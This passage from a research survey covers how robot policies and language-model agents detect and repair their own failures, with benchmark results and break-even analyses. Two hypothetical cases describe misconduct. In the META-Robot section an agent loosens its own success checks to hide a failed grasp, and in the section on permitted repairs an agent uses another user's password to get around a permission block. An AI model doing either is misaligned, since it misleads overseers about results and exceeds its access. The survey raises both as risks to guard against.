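| New image generated once from the disturbed scene | 59.6% |
| Random candidate | 57.1% |
| Candidate most similar to the current scene | 56.3% |
| Real camera image from earlier in the run | 62.3% |
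| Candidate chosen by the trained network | 74.0% |
| Best candidate, identified by trying them all | 80.4% |

Choosing at random from the same candidates as the trained network was hardly better than no repair, so nearly all the benefit came from how the network chose. Choosing by similarity was no better, perhaps because the robot cannot always get from a disturbed scene to the stage shown in the most similar image.

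The 74.0 per cent success rate assumes that the program knows when the disturbance happened. When it had to detect this from the movements of the arm and gripper, success fell to 64.4 per cent, which removed more than half the gain. On one suite, success was 73.3 per cent when the repair started immediately, 60.0 per cent after a delay of 20 steps, and 58.3 per cent after a delay of 40 steps, the same as with no repair. An accurate but slow detector would therefore be of little use here.

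In runs without added disturbances, B2FF raised success from 91.3 to 93.7 per cent when a person marked the point where each failure began, and to 92.0 per cent with automatic detection.

Shin and colleagues also tested retraining the policy instead. They used the same number of recovery trials to fine-tune UD-VLA in three ways on one suite. All three made it perform worse, with and without disturbances. Its success rate in ordinary runs fell from 93.2 per cent to between 66 and 79 per cent. This supports leaving a policy frozen when there is little recovery data, though a larger data set might change the result.

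In 90 trials with a real arm, the robot recovered 55 times when the scoring network had trained on 35 real failures and 50 times when it had trained only in simulation. Generating the images took about three minutes before each simulated run, which would be too slow for many real uses. B2FF also needs a policy that accepts a goal image, and it does not address misunderstood instructions or skills the policy never learned.

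### Taking a correction from a library

A retreat or a new goal image still leaves the frozen policy to find the right movements. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, instead train small policies that correct particular failures. Each one adds a correction to the VLA's action, so the VLA keeps working in the background. Their system builds its library in simulation and then uses it on a real robot:

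1. The VLA attempts a task in simulation. When it fails, a vision-language model watches the run and returns a structured description, with the kind of failure, the objects involved and the stage at which recovery should begin.
2. An ordinary program checks this description and turns it into a reward. It combines four measures that the researchers wrote, which reward getting closer to an object, grasping it, moving it to its target, and closing something such as a lid.
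3. A corrective policy learns from this reward by trial and error, starting from simulated scenes in which the failure has already happened. The library stores one such policy for each kind of failure.
4. On the real robot, the vision-language model receives five camera images taken 15 seconds apart. If it recognises a failure from the library with enough confidence, the matching policy starts to correct the VLA.

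The reward also has *gates*, which switch on some of its parts only at the right stage. If a can has fallen on the floor, moving it towards the bin earns no reward until the robot has grasped it. Otherwise the policy could collect reward by pushing the can along the floor.

Like the later metacognitive loop, ReCoVLA assigns an anomaly to a failure category, then uses the category to choose a response. But each category has only one corrective policy, so ReCoVLA cannot compare alternative responses.

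Hu and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: putting a cable and a box into a toolbox, sorting vegetables, and throwing away drink cans. Each version made 60 attempts in simulation and 60 on a real robot.

| Version, all with π0.5 | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No corrective policy | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| One corrective policy per task | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| One per kind of failure, without gates | 48.3% | 40.0% |
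| One per kind of failure, with gates | 66.7% | 61.7% |

Separate policies for each kind of failure scored 8 points higher than a single policy in simulation and 13 points higher on the real robot. With only 60 attempts, the standard error of each difference is about 9 points, so either gain could be due to chance. The gates added about 18 points in simulation and 22 on the real robot. They determine how the corrective policies train, so the larger improvement came from better corrections. Classifying the failure contributes to this because the gates depend on the category, but the experiment does not show how much.

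The robot also has to recognise the failure correctly. In 117 real failures, the vision-language model chose the right category 84.6 per cent of the time. The instruction specified the task, which left only two, three or five categories to choose from, so guessing would have been right 20 to 50 per cent of the time.

These categories describe the state of the scene, such as "can on the floor" or "lid still open", but not what caused it. The can may have fallen because the gripper was too loose or because the policy opened it too early. The robot doesn't need to know the cause to pick up the can, but an engineer would need it to prevent the next fall.

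When the vision-language model does not match a failure to any category in the library, no corrective policy starts and the VLA continues on its own. To add a category, the researchers have to recreate the failure in simulation, build its reward and train another policy, which they cannot do during a run. Hu and colleagues measured recognition only on the ten known categories, so their results do not show how often the model would mistake an unknown failure for a known one, which would make the robot carry out the wrong correction.

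The library works better with unfamiliar objects. When Hu and colleagues replaced pumpkins with tomatoes, the cable with tape and the cans with taller ones, the VLA alone succeeded in 10 per cent of real-world attempts and the full system in 53 per cent. The kinds of failure, such as dropping a vegetable, stayed the same.

### Adding recoveries during deployment

A robot with a fixed library of recoveries will eventually fail in a way the library does not cover. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new recovery programs and requests human demonstrations when the robot has no recovery that works.

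One method uses two learned policies. One performs the task, and the other carries out short recovery instructions such as "push the stuck ring down". A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) builds a simulated copy of the robot's workstation from recordings and attempts the task there. When it fails, it works out why and tests programs that might correct the problem. Successful attempts provide the first training data for both policies.

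On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy:

1. Every ten seconds, it compares recent images with the initial scene and decides whether to intervene. If so, it chooses a known recovery instruction or writes a new one.
2. If the robot has stalled without disturbing the scene, a person demonstrates the task.
3. If the scene is disturbed and the recovery policy has learned the instruction, that policy gets up to 50 seconds to restore the scene.
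4. The vision-language model checks the result. Objects need not be exactly where they started, as long as the robot can attempt the task again.
5. If the attempt fails, or if the instruction is new, a person demonstrates the recovery.

After each round, the team trains both policies on the successful runs and the demonstrations. The new recovery only becomes available for later failures, so the robot does not invent a recovery for the current one. The new recovery's instruction also gives the coding agent a problem to work on in simulation. The task policy is frozen only during a round, so these experiments combine recovery with ordinary retraining.

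Liu and colleagues tested three versions of a robot policy on four real tasks, such as stacking rings and packing a pencil box, with 80 runs per version. The original task policy succeeded in 23.8 per cent of runs, the retrained policy in 77.5 per cent, and the retrained policy with recovery in 87.5 per cent. Retraining accounted for most of the improvement. Recovery added eight successes and helped most with ring stacking and the pencil box, where one misplaced object can block every later step.

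People also had to help less. On one task, they took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. These numbers are small, and much of the decline probably came from having fewer failures to deal with, because the task policy itself improved from one success in eight to six in seven.

Experiments on two simulated benchmarks isolate the effect of the recovery programs better, because they add programs written by the agent to an existing task policy, MolmoAct2. On a version of LIBERO with changed layouts and instructions, Recova succeeded in 78.8 per cent of runs, compared with a published result of 33.5 per cent for MolmoAct2 alone. On the other benchmark, the figures are 64.9 and 36.0 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair to MolmoAct2, because a program can take over after the policy has used up its time and may then finish the task itself.

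Some of the programs change the approach, for example by gripping an object differently or opening an oven from another direction. Backtrack can't do this because it always returns control to the same policy.

The methods differ in how much their designers had to supply.

| | Backtrack | B2FF | ReCoVLA | Recova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Learned from labelled runs | Checks on movement, chosen by hand and calibrated on successful runs | Left to a vision-language model | Completion condition written by a vision-language model |
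| Possible causes | None | None | Failure categories named by a vision-language model | Failures named by language models as they occur |
| Available repairs | Reversal, written by hand | Images generated by the policy | Policies trained on hand-written reward parts | Programs written by an agent; human demonstrations |
| Selection rule | Thresholds chosen by testing | Learned from trials | One correction per category | Matching instruction, then human help |

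### Models that explain failures

ReCoVLA and Recova use general vision-language models to name failures, whereas REFLECT and AHA were designed specifically to explain them. REFLECT, by Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song (2023), summarises a robot's experience so that a language model can explain the failure and suggest a correction. AHA, by Jiafei Duan and colleagues (2025), is a vision-language model fine-tuned on failures its developers created by altering successful runs in a simulator.

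In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to data from real robots. They too start with successful runs. In simulation, they change the robot's actions so that it leaves its gripper open, misses the object, picks up the wrong one or puts it in the wrong place. They can't change the actions in a recorded run on a real robot, so they change the instruction or the images instead. For example, if a video shows a robot putting a carrot in a bowl, they may change the instruction to ask for a different object, or replace the final image with the first so that the robot appears to have done nothing.

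Pacaud and colleagues also create faulty plans, for instance by leaving out a step or changing the order. A larger model is then given each example and the reason for the failure, and writes an explanation. Guardian, a model with about 8 billion parameters, learns from more than 30,000 of these examples to write an explanation before deciding whether the plan or action was correct. The researchers found that training with explanations made these decisions more accurate.

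Guardian was tested on three sets of real-world examples that it had not trained on. The table gives the share of correct decisions about whether an action had succeeded.

| Model | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 77% | 79% |
| AHA | 64% | – | – |

The figure for AHA comes from its developers' own paper. Guardian outperformed GPT-4o on two of the sets and matched it on the third, where the examples came from a policy running on its own.

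These scores measure how well the models detect failures, not how well they name the causes. If a gripper closes beside a cup and Guardian reports that the robot picked up the wrong object, the explanation is wrong, but Guardian is still counted as correct because the action did fail. ReCoVLA's 84.6 per cent comes closer to measuring diagnosis, although its categories mostly describe the result of a failure rather than its cause.

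It is also hard to tell whether an explanation improves recovery. Pacaud and colleagues report that a robot system completed more tasks when they added Guardian to it. After a failure, the system plans again or repeats the action, and it can use the explanation as a hint for the new plan. Much of the improvement might come from simply knowing that the action failed. ReCoVLA's comparisons don't settle the question either, because none of the versions makes a plain retry after an alarm. A direct test would compare a retry, the correction for the named failure, and a random correction from the library, with the same alarms and time limit for each.

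The best recovery probably depends on the failure. Suppose a model diagnoses failures correctly 85 per cent of the time, the right correction works in 70 per cent of cases, and a wrong one works in 10 per cent. Choosing a correction based on the diagnosis then succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.61. If a ring is stuck on the tip of a peg, a retry might work only 5 per cent of the time, so using the diagnosis is far better. After a slightly missed grasp, a retry might work 75 per cent of the time, so the robot would do better to retry without a diagnosis.

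A robot that doesn't know which case it faces could retry first and ask for a diagnosis only if that fails. The failed retry would also be evidence, just as the failed attempt to back off was for the stalled rover. This order makes sense for a missed grasp on an empty table, but even one retry may be too risky if the object is a full glass near the edge.

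## Language-model agents that diagnose and repair their own runs

An agent built on a language model works entirely in words and code, so the same model can explain a failure and carry out the repair. In a robot, a vision-language model can explain why a grasp missed, but another program has to turn the explanation into a movement.

*MetaSkill* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case in which an agent had to find the date of a man's death and add up its digits. It found the date, 11 July 1302, and passed it to a tool, which returned 8. When the agent reviewed this step, it noticed a conflict with the required calculation and asked the tool for the parts of the sum. The tool could not read "July", so it had counted 2 for the day, 0 for the month and 6 for the year. The agent sent the date again as 11/07/1302 and got the correct sum, 2 + 7 + 6 = 15.

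No one had listed unreadable month names as a possible fault. The metacognitive loop had to choose from a fixed list of general responses, whereas a language model can write an expectation, a cause and a repair for the specific case. This removes much of the designer's work, but the model's suggestions may be wrong, and often the same model checks them.

### Correcting an answer without outside help

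In Reflexion, an early self-repair method that Noah Shinn and colleagues presented in 2023, the agent attempts a task, receives feedback such as a failed test, writes a short note about what went wrong, and reads the note before its next attempt. The model's parameters stay the same. In the same year, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

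An example with invented numbers shows how much it helps a model to know which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. When it reviews all its answers, it corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones, so its accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If a test shows which answers are wrong and the model revises only those, still correcting 30 per cent of them, its accuracy rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. A more accurate model has less room for mistakes when it reviews without a test. At 95 per cent accuracy and the same correction rate, reviewing lowers accuracy if the model spoils more than about 1.6 per cent of its right answers.

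Since 2023, many models have begun to work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often going back over earlier steps. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and cites several studies in which prompting models to reflect improved their reasoning. It also cites evidence that reasoning models make false claims with high confidence, and that flawed reflection can reinforce an error. Findings differ on how well models can judge their own confidence. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for every model and task, but a model's approval of its own answer is still weak evidence that the answer is right.

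Outside evidence, such as a failed test, an error message or a sensor reading, can contradict the model, as the zero for the month did in the date example. But the evidence must bear on the actual mistake. Wang and colleagues describe another question, in which the agent correctly identified a film, its producer and the producer's surname. It then used a tool to count combinations of letters and accepted the result, 6. When the agent reviewed its work, it approved the answer because each step followed from the one before. The answer was wrong, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the counting rule. No tool had reported an error, so the model's own opinion was the only check on what the result meant.

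### Finding the step that went wrong

Long runs also make the error harder to find. In a *multi-agent system*, several language-model agents with different roles, such as searching the web or writing code, pass work to one another. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

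The benchmark attributes a failed run to its *decisive error*, the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed, provided the later steps followed on correctly. Suppose a search agent reads a population figure for the wrong year at step 4, a second agent uses the figure at step 9, and a third misspells a word in the report at step 12. Correcting step 12 would leave the figure wrong. The second agent could have noticed the wrong year, so correcting either step 4 or step 9 would save the run, and step 4 is the decisive error because it comes first.

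Applying this definition is hard even for people. The experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed these cases until they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models in three ways:

1. The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
2. The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
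3. The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

Small errors in judgement compound in the last two methods. If a model wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good steps, it has a 23 per cent chance (0.95²⁹) of reaching a mistake at step 30 without stopping too early. Narrowing a 64-step log to one step by repeated halving takes six decisions, and if each has an 80 per cent chance of being right, all six will be right 26 per cent of the time. These rates are invented, and the calculations assume that errors are independent.

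The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the right agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the exact step. Some methods did worse than guessing. On logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, the best accuracy for the exact step was 8.77 per cent. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, were also not accurate enough for practical use.

These results are from 2025, so newer models may well do better. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) mentions two more specialised methods, AgenTracer, which trains a model specifically to trace failures, and RAFFLES, in which several evaluators check both the suspected fault and the reasoning behind it. A third, AgentForesight, looks for decisive errors during the run.

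An agent can sometimes repair a run without finding the exact step where it went wrong. Going back too far wastes time and money repeating some good work, while not going back far enough leaves the error in the record, where it affects everything that follows.

### Searching for a repair

Since any one diagnosis may be wrong, Lu and Zhang have their program, MARS, try several. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, which builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones:

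1. MARS starts from a failed run. The system has saved its complete state after every step, including the messages, each agent's memory and the outputs of tools, so MARS can resume from any of them.
2. A language model chooses one of three actions. *Rollback* removes the suspected error and everything after it. *Guided repair* adds advice to the next agent's prompt and lets the system run for four steps. *Continuation* lets it run for four steps without advice.
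3. A second prompt asks the model to judge the result. The model looks for 14 common kinds of failure, such as repeating a step or ignoring another agent, and gives a score from 0 to 1. A full score requires a complete answer, support from sources or code, and a separate derivation of the same answer.
4. MARS adds the score to the record of every state on the path, then chooses where to continue. It stops at a full score or after 75 rounds.

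To choose a branch, MARS adds a bonus for uncertainty to its average score:

average score + 1.41 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of visits to the state where the branches split, and n is the number of visits to the branch. In an invented example, the search has visited a state ten times and can choose among three branches.

| Branch | Visits | Average score | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the search terms | 4 | 0.8 | 1.87 |
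| Use another website | 3 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
| Rewrite the plan | 2 | 0.2 | 1.71 |

MARS continues with the search terms. If that branch scores 0.8 twice more, its bonus shrinks and MARS tries the other website next. A mistaken diagnosis therefore cannot delay the search for long, provided the judge's scores are reasonably accurate.

Lu and Zhang tested MARS on 1,310 failed runs from GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that require web searches and files, and AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web tasks. On the 165 GAIA questions, they compared MARS with three other repair methods. The Reflexion-style method writes a note about the failure and continues from the latest point where the run can resume. The single-path method uses the same actions as MARS but never compares branches. DoVer, an earlier method, changes the central agent's plan or messages and runs the system to the end.

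| Model | Before repair | Reflexion-style | DoVer | Single path | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6% | 29.7% | 35.2% | 37.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.5% | 17.6% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 14.5% | 17.0% | 22.4% | 20.0% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.8% | 43.6% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 60.0% |

A smaller experiment with 66 questions shows which parts of MARS matter. The full program brought the number of correct answers to 20. The number fell to 15 with only one branch per state. It also fell to 15 when every repair ran to the end of the task, which used 3.1 million tokens (pieces of text) per failure instead of 0.86 million. Removing the list of 14 failures lowered the number to 17, but three repeated runs of the full program gave between 18 and 20 correct answers, so the list may contribute very little.

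Lu and Zhang used the benchmark's answers to select the failed runs, so MARS could never spoil a successful one. In ordinary use, a person or a program would first have to detect the failure. If GPT-5.4-mini had to repair every run and spoiled a tenth of its successes, it would lose 3.6 of the 24 points it gained. The comparison also doesn't include a second attempt without diagnosis.

Rollback can restore messages and memory, but it cannot undo a sent email or a payment. The benchmark tasks mostly involve finding information, so rolling back did little harm.

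### Intervening while the agents work

MARS repairs a run after it has failed. Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, present a system from IBM that intervenes earlier. It runs beside the agents, so developers don't have to rewrite their task logic:

1. ResonAct receives a record of each message, tool call and model call as it happens. It continually updates measures such as the share of tool calls that fail.
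2. Fixed rules compare these measures with thresholds. A problem must persist for a set number of checks in a row before ResonAct reacts.
3. A language model reads the warning and the recent record, describes the problem, and names the agents or tools that are probably involved.
4. ResonAct chooses a remedy. Either a language model writes one, or a fixed table assigns a prepared, bounded action to the type of failure. The table also takes over if the model produces no output.
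5. ResonAct adds the remedy to an agent's prompt before its next call. It may tell the agent to avoid a failing tool, recover missing information or stop retrying.

The loop index is the share of agent calls that go to an agent already called in the same run. If the system calls agents A, B, A, A, C and A, three of the six calls are repeats and the index is 0.5. The repeats could come from an endless loop, or agent A may have had four files to read.

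Chintada and colleagues tested ResonAct with two small language models, Granite and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters. They used tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone and web apps, and 600 requests to a simulated sales department with ten specialised agents. Balanced accuracy in the table is calculated from the recall and false alarm rates they report, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

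| Tasks and model | Balanced accuracy | False alarms in healthy runs | Completed without ResonAct | Completed with ResonAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Granite | 64% | 73% | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| AppWorld, Qwen3 | 79% | 42% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| Sales, Granite | 58% | 54% | 80.8% | 88.0% |
| Sales, Qwen3 | 56% | 51% | 73.7% | 83.7% |

Detection on the sales tasks was hardly better than guessing, yet the agents' completion rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. A false alarm here usually only uses some computing time and adds a few sentences to a prompt. False alarms had similarly minor effects in the system that passed doubtful equations to a stronger model.

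The diagnosis may also have contributed less than the retry. In the sales test with Granite, ResonAct started 44 new attempts, and 43 succeeded. 43 out of 600 is 7.17 per cent, equal to the entire improvement in that test. A simple rule that retries failed requests might have achieved much of this, but Chintada and colleagues compare ResonAct only with agents that have no repair layer.

IBM has put the detection part into a technical preview of its agent platform. It left out the remedies because they can change the outcome of a customer's task and IBM wants to test them under controlled conditions first.

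### Repairing a step before replacing the method

Fixing one step doesn't help if the whole approach is wrong, so MetaSkill, the system from the date example, has two levels of repair. It has a library of 26 general methods, which a language model drafted and people checked and revised. Each method specifies when to use it, what to check, how to repair it and when to stop.

One of these methods separates a signal from a disturbance. An economist can use it to remove a long-term trend before studying short-term changes, and a video analyst can use it to remove the camera's movement before looking for moving objects. For each task, the agent picks a method, decides what plays the role of signal and disturbance, and chooses tools for the individual steps. Wang and colleagues describe what happens when a step goes wrong:

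1. Before the step, the agent writes down the result it expects and what would make it change its plan. Afterwards, it compares the result with these notes.
2. If they disagree, it looks for a local cause, such as a missing input or an unsuitable tool. It keeps the results that are still valid and repeats only the work that depends on the error.
3. It reconsiders the method if the task doesn't meet the method's conditions, or if the method's own checks and repairs cannot settle the question.
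4. After a change of method, it decides which earlier results it can still use.

In the video example, some movement may remain after the agent has removed the camera's motion, either because an object is really moving or because the estimate of the camera's motion is poor. The local repair is to improve that estimate. If this doesn't show which explanation is right, the agent can switch to a method that looks for an observation that would distinguish between them. Circuit diagnosis uses the same reasoning to choose where to measure. By default, the agent may switch methods once and make one targeted repair after a failed review, so it cannot keep revising forever.

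Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter on 89 varied tasks from SkillsBench, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Every version in the table could use the benchmark's *skills*, written procedures for particular kinds of work.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Skills only | 47 (52.8%) |
| Model writes its own method for each task | 48 (53.9%) |
| Library added to the prompt as text | 49 (55.1%) |
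| General planning, checking and repair, without the library | 51 (57.3%) |
| Full system without changes of method | 54 (60.7%) |
| Full system | 58 (65.2%) |

The ability to change methods added four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The library did better than the methods the model wrote for itself by ten tasks, which suggests that a language model can do without a designer's methods but works better with them. The library also helped more when the system enforced its steps and checks than when the model only read about them.

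On ToolHop, a set of 995 questions that require several tool calls in a row, MetaSkill answered 64.7 per cent correctly, compared with 61.2 per cent for the best alternative using the same model. Its advantage was largest on chains of five or more steps, where it scored 70.1 per cent against 57.0 per cent. The extra checking can greatly increase token use. With one coding agent on SkillsBench, MetaSkill used 4.3 million tokens per task, three times as many as the version with skills only.

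### Checks that the agent writes itself

People wrote the thresholds in ResonAct and the methods in MetaSkill. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *META-Robot*, leave more of this to the language model. Their system controls a robot by writing programs, and it also writes the checks that decide whether each action worked:

1. A language model divides the task into steps. For each step, it writes code and one or more *predicates*, which are conditions that are either true or false.
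2. After every action, the system evaluates the predicates using camera images, joint forces or the state of the gripper.
3. If a required predicate is false, the system makes a local repair. It revises the code around the failed action and tries again, up to a limit. If this doesn't help, it records the problem and continues.
4. If the whole task fails, a global repair follows. The model reads the record of all the predicates, suggests causes, and may revise the program, the observations or the predicates. The robot then repeats the entire task.
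5. The system stores successful repairs, together with their predicates, for later tasks.

A robot may need new checks for a task such as folding a thin towel. The camera can't reliably show whether the gripper has reached the cloth, but the forces in the joints change when the gripper touches the table. The system therefore checks for contact first, and later checks that the cloth has risen with the gripper. With force and gripper signals, the robot succeeded in five of eight attempts at folding the towel and five of eight at stacking biscuits on bread, but it never succeeded at either task without them. Over seven real tasks, it succeeded in 44 of 56 attempts, but it inserted a plug correctly in only three of eight.

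Feng and colleagues also removed the predicates in simulation, on LIBERO tabletop tasks with changed positions or instructions. Success fell on all six sets of tasks, by 15 points on average, and from 95.8 to 76.0 per cent on one set. These results used GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than those in the tests of MARS and ResonAct. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, META-Robot had lower scores on every set, and an earlier system called ASPIRE scored higher than META-Robot on two of the six.

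A larger library of repairs did not always help. Feng and colleagues froze the library and tested it on longer, unfamiliar tasks. When the instructions had changed, success rose from 31.8 per cent with half the library to 37.0 per cent with all of it. When parts of the scene had been swapped, success fell from 21.2 per cent with half the library to 8.2 per cent with all of it. They selected each partial library at random and only once, so the particular selection may explain the difference.

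Letting the agent revise its checks is useful because an expectation can be wrong, but it also gives the agent an easy way to hide a failure. Suppose a predicate requires the towel to rise 5 centimetres and the towel slips out at 3. If the agent lowers the requirement to 2 centimetres, the predicate becomes true although the grasp is no better. Repeating the entire task guards against this only if something other than the revised predicates decides whether the task succeeded. A simulator can do this in a benchmark, but in a home a person might have to look at the towel.

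### Knowing about a weakness and acting on it

All these systems assume that a language model will change its behavior when it has evidence of a problem. Upreti and colleagues doubt this, partly because of a benchmark of 16 models in *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026).

Wang gave the models 5,000 questions from eight domains. A domain counted as weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each requiring skills from two domains. For each part of a task, a model could work alone, use a tool or pass the work on. The *confident failure rate* is the share of parts from weak domains in which the model worked alone and got the answer wrong.

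| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| Model receives no information about its scores | 60.0% |
| Model sees its scores in each domain | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| Outside program enforces limits based on the scores | 14.3% |

Seeing their own scores did not make the models more careful. An instruction helped somewhat, and the outside program helped far more. The program's figure exaggerates the benefit, though, because work that a model hands off never counts as a confident failure, even if the recipient gets it wrong. The model would have correctly done about 39 per cent of the parts that the program handed off.

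The share of work that ends up correct is a fairer measure. Wang estimates that it rises from 37.3 to 47.5 per cent if the recipient is right about half the time, and by 25 percentage points if the recipient is right 80 per cent of the time. Enforcing the limits is therefore worthwhile if the agent can send its work to a recipient that is more likely to get it right.

In a separate test, the models predicted how well they would do on questions that combined two domains. Every model's average confidence was above 73 per cent, but none got more than 54 per cent right. Most of the models were open, and the only leading commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may make better use of information about themselves.

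### Deciding which repairs to permit

The four systems leave different amounts of work to their designers.

| | MARS | ResonAct | MetaSkill | META-Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Hand-written failure patterns and scoring guide | Hand-written measures and thresholds | Written by the model, guided by the library | Written and revised by the model |
| Possible causes | Proposed by the model | Hand-written failure types; details from the model | Proposed by the model | Proposed by the model |
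| Available repairs | Three actions, with advice from the model | Advice from the model, or prepared actions | New inputs, tools or task readings; one of 26 methods | New code, observations or checks |
| Selection rule | Tree search using the model's scores | The model or a fixed table | Step first, then method | Action first, then whole task |

Language models largely supply the possible causes of a failure, and they can also supply the repairs. Letting them choose repairs freely carries a risk that a fixed list of responses does not, because an agent that treats every obstacle as a fault may also treat a restriction as something to repair.

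During a run, a fault and a deliberate restriction can look identical. For example, a database may reject a change because the agent's password has expired, in which case the agent should ask for a new one, or because the agent lacks permission to change the data, in which case it should stop. If the agent instead finds another user's password in a file and uses it, the database accepts the change and every check on the task's progress passes. A better diagnosis would not necessarily prevent this, because the agent may identify the restriction correctly and still look for a way around it.

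The set of permitted repairs therefore has to be fixed outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it. ResonAct's table of prepared actions is a partial solution. It limits what the repair layer can recommend, but the recommendation is only text in a prompt, which the agent may not follow. Access rights are stricter. In the AppWorld tests, Chintada and colleagues gave each specialised agent access to a single app, so a repair that needed another app had to go through the agent in charge of the whole task.

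Fixed limits will also block some harmless repairs. The agent can still propose such a repair to a person, who can check whether the obstacle is a fault or a rule.

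## When a repair layer does harm

A repair layer can make an agent perform worse, because it sometimes interrupts a run that would have succeeded. This is more likely when the agent already succeeds most of the time, since most of the runs the layer could interrupt don't need repair.

### The break-even point

Anderson and colleagues give a condition for the metacognitive loop to be worth having. Over some period, the loop correctly detects D problems and raises F false alarms. V is the average value of responding to a real problem, and I is the average cost of an unnecessary intervention. The loop improves performance if

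D × V > F × I

V, the value of the response, is the area between the curve of the agent's performance over time and the curve it would have followed without the response. The same comparison measures the performance lost to a false alarm. That loss depends on the repair, and is much larger for discarding a Q-learner's policy than for making the agent explore for a while.

Landeg and Tambe count whole runs instead. In their formula for Backtrack, F is the share of runs that fail without the repair layer, and S is the share that succeed. The layer recovers a share c of the failures and disrupts a share b of the successes, so the success rate changes by

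cF − bS

This is positive if b/c is smaller than F/S.

The two conditions are the same if performance means the number of successful runs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs would fail without the layer. The layer raises an alarm in 80 of them and rescues half of those, so D × V is 80 × 0.5 = 40 runs. It also raises an alarm in 90 of the 900 good runs and spoils a tenth of those, so the loss from false alarms is 90 × 0.1 = 9 runs, and the net gain is 31 runs. In Landeg and Tambe's terms, c is 40/100 and b is 9/900. Their formula gives 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.031, which is also 31 runs per 1,000.

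Counting runs is simpler, but a robot that finishes late after a needless retreat still counts as a success. Anderson and colleagues' version can include the delay, and they also consider the computing resources that monitoring uses.

The benefit of a repair layer depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Suppose a layer recovers 25 per cent of failures and disrupts 4 per cent of successes. These two rates are invented, but the failure rates in the table come from Landeg and Tambe's tests. LIBERO-Object is one of the benchmark's three suites of shorter tasks.

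| | SmolVLA on LIBERO-Long | π0.5 on LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail without the layer | 39.0% | 0.8% |
| Gain from recovered failures | 9.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Loss from disrupted successes | 2.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Change in success rate | +7.3 points | −3.8 points |

With these values of c and b, the layer breaks even at a failure rate of about 14 per cent. On LIBERO-Object, where π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, disrupting 1 per cent of the successes would outweigh recovering every failure.

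Backtrack did better than this on LIBERO-Object, where it raised π0.5's success rate by 0.16 points. Taken at face value, that gain limits the share of successes it disrupted to about 0.6 per cent, even if it recovered every failure. Landeg and Tambe report only the net change, so c and b are unknown. SmolVLA's gain of 7.4 points on LIBERO-Long is consistent with the invented rates, but also with a layer that recovered 19 per cent of failures and disrupted no successes.

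Backtrack lowered the success rate in three of the twelve combinations of policy and suite, all on short tasks. The losses were 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36 percentage points, or five, five and nine runs out of 2,500, so they may be due to chance. Landeg and Tambe also chose the settings on LIBERO-Long, where failures are most common, and used them unchanged on the other suites.

### Rare failures and false alarms

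When failures are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of failures and raises an alarm in 5 per cent of good runs. The table shows the results over 10,000 runs at the same two failure rates.

| | 39% of runs fail | 0.8% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 3,510 of 3,900 | 72 of 80 |
| False alarms | 305 in 6,100 good runs | 496 in 9,920 good runs |
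| False alarms per failure detected | 0.09 | 6.9 |

At the lower failure rate, the layer is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding to a real failure is at least about seven times the harm from a false alarm. A conformal threshold doesn't prevent this, because it limits the share of good runs that trigger an alarm, and nearly all the runs are good. A repair layer can also become harmful when developers improve the policy underneath it, because failures become rarer. Developers should therefore test the layer again after each update, even if the detector is as accurate as before.

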